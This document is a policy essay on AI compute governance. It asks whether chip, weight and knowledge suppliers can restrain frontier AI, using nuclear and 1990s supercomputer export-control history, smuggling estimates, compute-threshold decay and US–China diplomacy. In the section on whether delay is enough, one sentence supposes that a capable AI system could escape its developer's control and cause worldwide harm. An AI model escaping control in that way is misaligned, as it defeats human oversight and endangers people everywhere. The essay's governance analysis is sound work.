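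When an input has only one supplier, no competitor can undercut its refusal to sell. Undercutting was the main problem for the reactor sellers of the 1970s. But a single supplier bears the whole loss from refusing, and its government may decide to allow the sale. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 to China, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies could order the chip only months later, and only for certain institutions and uses.

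China's own production of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Its output would match the computing power of 23 million H100s (a chip it introduced in 2022) and Huawei's that of 880,000, or less than 4 percent as much. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, while Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese lag at five to ten years.

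Huawei's main constraint is currently a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. If it used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Suppliers may therefore achieve more for now by withholding memory than finished processors, though Epoch AI expects Huawei's slower processors to become the main constraint from about 2028.

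Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. Huawei's experience partly supports this. In 2024 and 2025 it stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and processor wafers, and built many of its chips from them. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026. The stockpile thus gave Huawei about two years of production, but stockpiling can't replace steady access to new parts.

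#### Finding the chips

Large training sites are hard to hide. The biggest data centres use nearly a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared site by its heat, and that the site's electricity use roughly indicates how much computing it does. Neither method shows whether the chips are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

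Software can often identify AI training if the data centre cooperates. In tests on ten types of model, classifiers did this with 95 percent accuracy, based on signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Chips that securely measure their own use would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

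Withholding chips requires none of this, because suppliers mainly need to know where the chips went. Their record of tracking them is poor. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics exposed one probable route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such comparisons can reveal a smuggling route only after the servers have arrived.

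Rented compute is easier to take back because the provider can cut off the customer. The provider's billing records also show which chips the customer used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But a customer can split a job among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could have passed as 58 separate jobs, each small enough to escape notice. Unless the providers shared information, none of them would see the whole run.

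### Published weights

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor customers, limit their use, update the safeguards or shut the model down. It loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. Anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and pass it on without telling anyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI published. Existing copies would still work if OpenAI withdrew it.

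Even a developer that has never published its weights would struggle to prove that it had destroyed them. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors could watch an engineer delete the file and still not know whether another copy existed. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

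The best models with published weights, called open-weight models, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed by an average of four months. In April, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, against 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap is somewhat wider for cyberattack and cyberdefence skills, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Companies may also have better models that they haven't released, which these figures would not include.

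A state that loses access to the best American model can therefore download one nearly as good as the best of a few months earlier. A few months could matter a lot if defenders use them to fix software flaws, but the delay is short compared with the decade or more that India waited for a rocket engine. The delay would grow if companies stopped publishing weights, but Chinese suppliers would have to stop too, so the countries that control the chip supply couldn't bring this about alone.

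Open weights also benefit constrained states by letting people adapt a model to a neglected language, run it privately and depend less on a few foreign companies. Withholding them would revive and strengthen the old complaint that supplier controls obstruct peaceful uses, since far more people can use a language model than a reprocessing plant.

Selling access to a closed model can also spread its capabilities. Even if the supplier keeps the weights secret, a customer could train a smaller rival on the model's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute, as Anson Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI.

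Research knowledge is the hardest input to withhold once researchers have published it. Barnett suggests that governments could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. That might slow new discoveries, but it wouldn't remove published ones from circulation. It would also be much less effective if AI systems did the research.

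### How a compute threshold leaks

Because a model's weights are so hard to control once it has been trained, many proposals would limit training instead. They would restrict any training run that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. But better methods and data keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability.

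Ho's best guess is that this number falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates also vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of about 3.2, based on what it costs to run open models at a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for better hardware.
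- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by giving subjective weights to the trends at different levels of capability. MIRI, where Barnett works, is a research institute that favours halting frontier development.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, and that governments ban all runs above 10²⁵. The safety margin is then a factor of 100. At Ho's rate, the operations needed fall tenfold each year, so after two years anyone can train the model without crossing the threshold. If the yearly improvement is a factor of *r*, the margin lasts ln 100 / ln *r* years, which is about four years if *r* is 3.2 and just over one if it is 60.

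Cheaper chips also make it harder for suppliers to rely on cost to keep buyers out. According to *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. Combined with Ho's rate, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 15 each year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $67 million in one year, $4.5 million in two and $300,000 in three.

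A fixed compute threshold can become outdated, as the one in the European Union's AI Act shows. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, which would put it above the threshold, and that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, which would put it below. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

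Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would catch more universities and ordinary businesses. Below some point, they would have to monitor computers that are too common to track.

The leak may be slower for a state that is short of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discusses an analysis that attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to methods that save more compute the larger the training run. The total gain was 6,930-fold, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If that is right, a developer limited to small runs would miss much of the gain. Ho finds the argument suggestive but warns that the experiments were tiny and that the analysis extrapolated from them to runs about 100,000 times larger. Small developers also benefit from distillation and better data, and the analysis left out gains from better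 data.

*Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China. At Ho's rate, software progress would take about ten months to make up for that sevenfold difference. Chinese developers lag by only four months, perhaps because they learn from American models' answers, or because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

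### Supercomputers, 1986 to 2002

Suppliers have tried to withhold computing power before. In the mid-1980s American and Japanese companies made practically all of the world's supercomputers, which can forecast the weather and simulate nuclear explosions. India wanted one to predict the monsoon. While Washington hesitated, India showed interest in a Japanese model, so in November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on rules for competing over the sale. A month later, The Christian Science Monitor reported that Washington was complaining that Japan wasn't keeping to them. Although there were only two supplier countries and they were close allies, each had reason to worry about losing the order.

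Some American officials were willing to sell India older technology. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, replied that India would not pull a machine out of the "garbage pit". In October 1987 India settled for a $20 million single-processor Cray, less sophisticated than the one it had sought. Until then, Cray had sold this model only to Western allies and an oil company in Saudi Arabia (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi under strict conditions, with American security in place until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram 1996, *Fray over Cray*).

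Cray built a second supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but it never arrived. Washington had set conditions on the sale because of India's nuclear and missile programmes, and these held it up. In March 1993 the $10 million machine was still at the factory in Wisconsin, where engineers used it to test spare parts.

By then India had its own alternative. C-DAC, a computing centre the government set up in 1988, produced the first PARAM supercomputer in 1991. PARAM used many imported microprocessors working in parallel instead of one very fast custom processor. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 of the machines, four of them abroad, according to Martin and Raghuram.

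PARAM is often cited as an example of denial that backfired, and the refusals did give India a strong reason to build it. But American supporters of the refusals also claimed PARAM as a success, since India had been forced to make do with its own machine. These views can both be right, as with India's rocket engine. The embargo had also protected Indian supercomputer builders from their strongest competitor, and they were alarmed when Washington relaxed it and Cray returned with better machines in 1996. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, suspected the United States of wanting to stop a supercomputer industry from developing in India.

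#### The rising limit

The Clinton administration replaced the older controls with four tiers of countries, from close allies, which could buy almost anything, to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* lists India, China and Pakistan in the third tier. Military buyers there faced stricter limits than civilian ones. Officials measured each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and they kept having to raise the limit:

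| Date | Main threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| By January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The first two figures come from testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the third comes from The Register (2001). The limit rose 127-fold in six years, with most of the increase coming at the end.

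Faster processors explain part of the increase, but buyers had also learned to link ordinary computers into clusters. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines. A country could buy many computers below the limit and connect them into a system well above it. LinuxSecurity reported that the White House acknowledged it could do little about clusters.

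When President Bush raised the limit again in 2002, the GAO still found the increase inadequately justified, IT World Canada reports. His administration had argued that powerful computers would soon be on sale everywhere and that clusters could rival supercomputers. The GAO noted in its summary that the administration's report had focused on whether buyers could get such machines. Evidence that buyers can get around a control doesn't show how much harm dropping it would do, especially since clusters suit some problems much better than others.

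Governments raised the supercomputer limit to exempt machines that had become common. A limit on AI training would have to fall over time to keep covering the same capability, so officials worried about danger would want to lower it while those who wanted to exempt ordinary users would want to raise it.

Huawei now takes an approach similar to C-DAC's. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its chips to make up for their weakness, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But the clusters of the 1990s defeated the controls because their builders could buy as many ordinary processors as they liked, and Huawei can't get as many chips as it wants.

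The experience of the older regimes would apply more directly if developers could train frontier models on widely available hardware. Ansari reports that start-ups have already used computers spread across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, has about 100 times as many, roughly a trillion.

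## Whether AI restraint could be imposed without consent

The United States and a few allies can refuse to sell most of what a country needs to train a frontier model. The case for using this power to limit frontier AI everywhere, whether or not the constrained states agree, rests on five premises:

1. A few suppliers control an input that other states cannot soon replace.
2. Those suppliers would rather withhold it than sell it.
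3. Most other states will comply, or cannot build frontier AI anyway.
4. The suppliers can buy off or hold back the few states that could build it.
5. Delay, with some leakage, is enough for the purpose.

If the five premises are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent.

### Control over chips, and the will to withhold them

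The control is real for now. Nvidia's chips will provide about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's this year. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under an American licence, because they were trying to build up their own supply. A supplier has little leverage over a buyer that is already learning to do without it. An embargo also can't take back the chips Chinese companies already own, so it can slow the growth of China's computing power but not reverse it.

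Suppliers control chips, the key input to AI, but nobody knows how long that will last. Their control will matter less if developers come to need fewer chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from larger training runs, and concedes that the case for governing AI through chips would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed this. Ho estimates that the compute needed for a given capability already falls tenfold a year.

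It is unclear whether the governments that control the supply of advanced chips want to withhold them to restrain AI. American controls on these chips began in October 2022 and depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Belfield thinks these governments cooperate because they share American worries about China and value their alliance with Washington. Those are reasons to keep chips from China, but not for any government to limit its own companies.

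US policy has also wavered. Washington allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, but on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. An ally may therefore give up sales to support a US policy that later changes.

The great powers of the 1970s already had the weapons they wanted to keep from others. The United States is still trying to build the most capable AI, and Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States is therefore willing to withhold chips from a rival. That is enough for a denial regime, but it doesn't limit frontier AI in the United States.

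### Other states, and China

Most states can't build frontier AI alone. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. But at Ho's rate, a developer could reach the same capability in 2034 with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, which would put it within reach of many states that could never lead.

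A state can also undermine a limit by hosting other people's training runs. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven" and doubts that suppliers would sell it chips. Their refusal is plausible for a site that needs its own power station, but it might not stop small shipments, since smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

Compliance would also cost these states more than the NPT did, because frontier AI has much greater civilian value than a bomb. Verdier's model can show the difference. Suppose that building frontier AI brings an economic benefit *v* on top of the security value *z*, whether or not the state's rival builds it too. The payment *a* that persuades a state to join must then satisfy

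*a* ≥ *z* + *v* − *c* − *d*.

As before, *c* is the cost of building and *d* is the penalty for staying out. The worried state in the NPT example would join for a payment of 3, but would need 7 if *v* were 4. Suppliers could provide most of the extra payment by letting the state use their models. So most states might well accept a limit on building frontier AI if they could keep using it and trusted the suppliers not to cut them off.

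China is the hardest case, because it already builds models that trail the best American ones by months. Chip controls slow it but have not stopped it. Some strategists would also use threats. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would deter the others from seeking dominance through AI by being able to attack their AI infrastructure. But attacking Chinese data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not have to fear when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. China could also make the same threat, so the arrangement could restrain the United States as well.

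Buying China off would be difficult, as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests. Under that plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. If that is right, the United States would have to offer China either the chips to catch up or a limit on American AI. Either way, it would be seeking China's consent rather than imposing restraint without it.

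### Is delay enough?

Nuclear controls outlived several failures. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb, but it was still worth stopping the next country, because each additional arsenal adds to the danger. With AI, a single failure might make it pointless to stop the next developer, if one sufficiently capable system could escape its developer's control and cause worldwide harm, or give its developer a decisive advantage over everyone else.

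If ten developers remain outside a limit and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing it in the next few years, the expected number of crossings is 0.5. Suppliers trying to keep down the number of nuclear states would consider that a good result. But the chance that at least one of the ten crosses is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and if a single crossing defeats the limit's purpose, that is also the chance that the limit fails. These numbers are invented, and the developers' chances would not be independent, since developers copy one another. Still, the example shows why a rate of leakage that suppliers could tolerate for nuclear weapons might be far too high for AI.

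Whether delay is enough therefore depends on what it is for. If suppliers want time to repair vulnerable software or learn how to control more capable systems, a delay is useful even if every developer eventually catches up. At Ho's rate, cutting an outsider's compute tenfold would delay it by about a year, and Ho's 80 percent range for the rate implies a delay of between seven months and a little over three years. That is short compared with the delay that denial caused India's rocket programme. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for urgency partly on a forecast that companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. People who believe that forecast would value even one extra year highly.

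In one study in Hatz's review, Ord uses the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the first atomic bomb, to argue that key ideas would leak to rival teams even under wartime security, leaving the leader very little time for safety work. In another, Stafford and colleagues find in a model of technology races that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which suggests that widening the gap could make the race safer. Both could be right, since a larger lead would help but the leader may not be able to keep it.

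The leader also has to decide how to use the time. If American companies keep advancing, denial keeps China behind but doesn't reduce the dangers of American systems. If they stop at some level, Chinese companies can reach it and go further. Judging by how far Chinese models have recently lagged or by the difference in compute, catching up would take four to ten months, or longer if their progress slowed without newer American models to learn from. So without China's consent, denial could support a pause in frontier AI for perhaps a year or two, but a permanent limit would need something else.

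### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz's review covers 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of such comparisons point out that software is hard to monitor, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies lead the field. They also point out that governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Several note that the IAEA, the most popular model for an AI agency, has had trouble enforcing its rules.

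The point about private companies is the weakest of these against a supplier regime, because private companies also made the reactors, pumps and compressors of the 1970s, and governments controlled these goods through export licences. Algorithms and model weights are hard to monitor. Chips are less so, which is why many proposals concentrate on hardware, but Sastry and colleagues warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

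Speed is a much bigger problem. The Nuclear Suppliers Group recently spent five years reviewing its arrangements for enrichment technology. At Ho's rate, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall 100,000-fold in that time. A group that worked by consensus at the NSG's pace would be enforcing a compute limit that no longer restricted the capabilities it was meant to control.

Disagreement about AI's risks may be the biggest obstacle to cooperation among suppliers, because it weakens their motive to cooperate. In the 1970s, suppliers withheld some nuclear plants partly because they feared that another country would get nuclear weapons. A government that expects AI to be mostly beneficial would see little gain in safety from giving up a sale.

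Hatz replies that historical comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because they supply concepts, show what won't work, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one of proposals to copy nuclear institutions, because those proposals depend on the technologies being alike in the relevant ways.

### A US-led denial club

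Part of such a club already exists. Besides the chip controls, the United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed less than a year ago to secure the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the declaration sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and its signatories promise to work together to protect them. The nuclear suppliers also started with a common list, which they agreed on in the Zangger Committee.

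The ten are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration does not include the Netherlands, which makes the best chip-printing machines, or Taiwan, which makes most of the best processors. Both cooperate with the American chip controls, but the declaration is not an agreement among all the important suppliers.

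The partnership includes some important buyers. In 2024 Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent limits on their access to chips. The Emirates have now signed, which suggests a partnership can win over a reluctant buyer. However, promising to protect a supply chain is much easier than accepting a limit on one's own AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Washington* (2026) reported in June that 35 nations were taking part in the wider American push for trusted AI supply chains, so many more governments have shown interest than have signed the November text.

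Only the members of a denial club have to agree to it, so it needs less consent than the other designs but also achieves less. It could keep China and other outsiders behind for a while, but frontier AI development would continue in the United States under whatever rules the US government chose.

If the members also limited their own companies, they would reduce the danger from their own systems and could answer the complaint that they keep for themselves what they deny to others. But every month of restraint would bring China closer to catching up, giving each member a growing reason to lift the limits. The club would then need a far tighter embargo or an agreement with China.

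### A joint American and Chinese arrangement

The United States and China could together restrict others much more effectively than either could alone. The United States and its allies control the best chips, while China is the most likely source of substitutes and publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. If both withheld their chips and models, a third country would have nowhere to buy the hardware and no recent model to download. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained other states in a similar way when they cooperated on the NPT.

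Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. The US and Chinese governments are at least talking. Their presidents have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a fourth meeting is due in Miami in December.

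The September summit produced the firmer text. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, in a fact sheet quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next round of the dialogue was due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the channel, but Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

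Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement between the two men, and doesn't mention military decisions. Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military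 AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military promise would work.

None of these commitments limits model training, chip sales or the publication of weights. Some have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, five years before the NPT was ready for signature. The hotline shows that rivals can begin with something this modest, but it didn't cause the treaty, and five years is a long time in AI.

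The United States is also pursuing the denial club. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and sent its president to meet Xi on 19 November. China has little reason to discuss joint limits with a country that is trying to keep it behind, unless those limits would also slow the United States.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. A cap on frontier AI would constrain the leading country first, so the country behind would give up less by supporting it. This may be part of the appeal of safety cooperation for China. Xi may also be worried about the technology, and the two motives are hard to tell apart while he proposes nothing specific.

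If the two countries restricted others but not themselves, the most dangerous race, between two closely matched rivals, would continue. If they limited themselves too, each would have to verify the other's compliance. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Very large data centres are easy to find. Smuggled or undeclared chips are the weak point, because a government that didn't know how many chips its rival had could not be sure that the rival had stopped.

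States outside the talks would be subject to any such arrangement, but they haven't united against the controls. Dozens have moved towards the American supply-chain group, while many supported China's December resolution at the UN on peaceful uses of technology. Some may do both. States outside the talks would lose a lot if the United States and China colluded, because they can still play one off against the other, as India did with rival reactor suppliers in the 1950s.

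### Access in return for compliance

Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would allow sales of advanced chips in large quantities to states that regulate frontier AI and bar sales to states that don't. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would set safety standards and monitor compliance. A state that failed to comply could qualify later, which makes the agreement more flexible than an embargo on named countries.

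Suppliers would build the system in stages. They would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where the registry placed them. Later chips would help enforce the rules. For example, a chip could respond to a coded message, and the delay in its response would show whether someone had moved it to another country. A chip could also stop working unless its electronic certificate was regularly renewed. In the last stage, states outside the system would lose the right to buy advanced chips.

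Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, could seem as unfair as the NPT and might antagonise China. He replies that existing controls already shut China out, whereas the agreement would offer it a way back in. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. China would then have to seek approval from a body in which it had no voice, which is the complaint buyers have made about the NSG for decades. A chip that stops working without a certificate also gives its supplier a power that no reactor seller ever had, so a cautious government might prefer a slower Huawei chip that nobody abroad could switch off.

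Hatz describes two related proposals. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would combine domestic regulation, broad sharing of AI's benefits and restrictions on selling chips to states that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, under norms for its use, and share its benefits with others. Both go further than the vague promise of exchange in Article IV of the NPT, but states that complied would need to know exactly what they would receive.

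These designs fit the model above better than plain denial does, because suppliers reward compliance with the benefit that a state would otherwise lose. They still depend on the leaders' own conduct. Belfield's agreement would bar members, too, from using their chips for excessively risky training runs. That would bring it closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which India accepted because it applied to everyone. But it would also require Washington to stop an American company's training run if the run broke the rules, and Trump's position in Shenzhen makes that very unlikely at present.

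Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a limit that would apply to everyone. Governments would set a ceiling on the compute used in any training run and enforce it with limits built into chips, a global registry, checks on customers, export controls and quotas on chip production. Experts would lower the ceiling as models needed less compute to reach a given level of performance. This answers the objection that a fixed threshold goes out of date, though each reduction would bring more ordinary users under the rules.

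A production quota would restrict what Nvidia could make for American customers as well as for foreign ones. The scheme is therefore a prohibition, and it needs the consent of the United States, China and the main chipmaking states. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they don't assume the political will exists. Timing is also a problem, because the estimates Ansari cites imply that chips that measure their own use would take at least five and a half years to develop and deploy widely. On those estimates, they would arrive well after the 2027 or 2028 danger date that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite. Registries and export controls could be ready sooner, but they are easier to evade.

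### Parallels to India's accommodation

At first glance, India's place in Pax Silica resembles its nuclear exemption. In both cases the United States brought India into a technology partnership while competing with China, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the Pax Silica declaration in the context of that competition.

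But this time there was little to exempt India from. The nuclear exemption had ended a long-standing ban. The nearest equivalent in AI was a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule for every country that May, before companies had to comply. India then became one of the first ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, alongside Japan and Britain.

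The timing of India's entry could matter more than the terms. India has no vote on the NSG's guidelines, but in Pax Silica it can help identify the sensitive technologies while the framework is still new. Taking part doesn't guarantee India any chips, but it makes Pax Silica harder to describe as a cartel of rich countries and gives India a reason to defend rules it might otherwise have attacked.

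Companies could also accommodate some countries by choosing where to offer their best models, and they already exclude others. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. A government could turn such decisions into policy by reserving the strongest models for approved countries.

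A country on the approved list would get much less than India got in 2008. India can stockpile the uranium it buys, and it keeps a reactor once a supplier has built it. A customer using a model over the internet doesn't own the model, and the supplier can cut off access the same day. Suppliers would find granting this access easier to accept than India's exemption, because they would give up no lasting control. But the customer would know it could be cut off, and for many purposes it could instead download an open-weight model only a few months behind.
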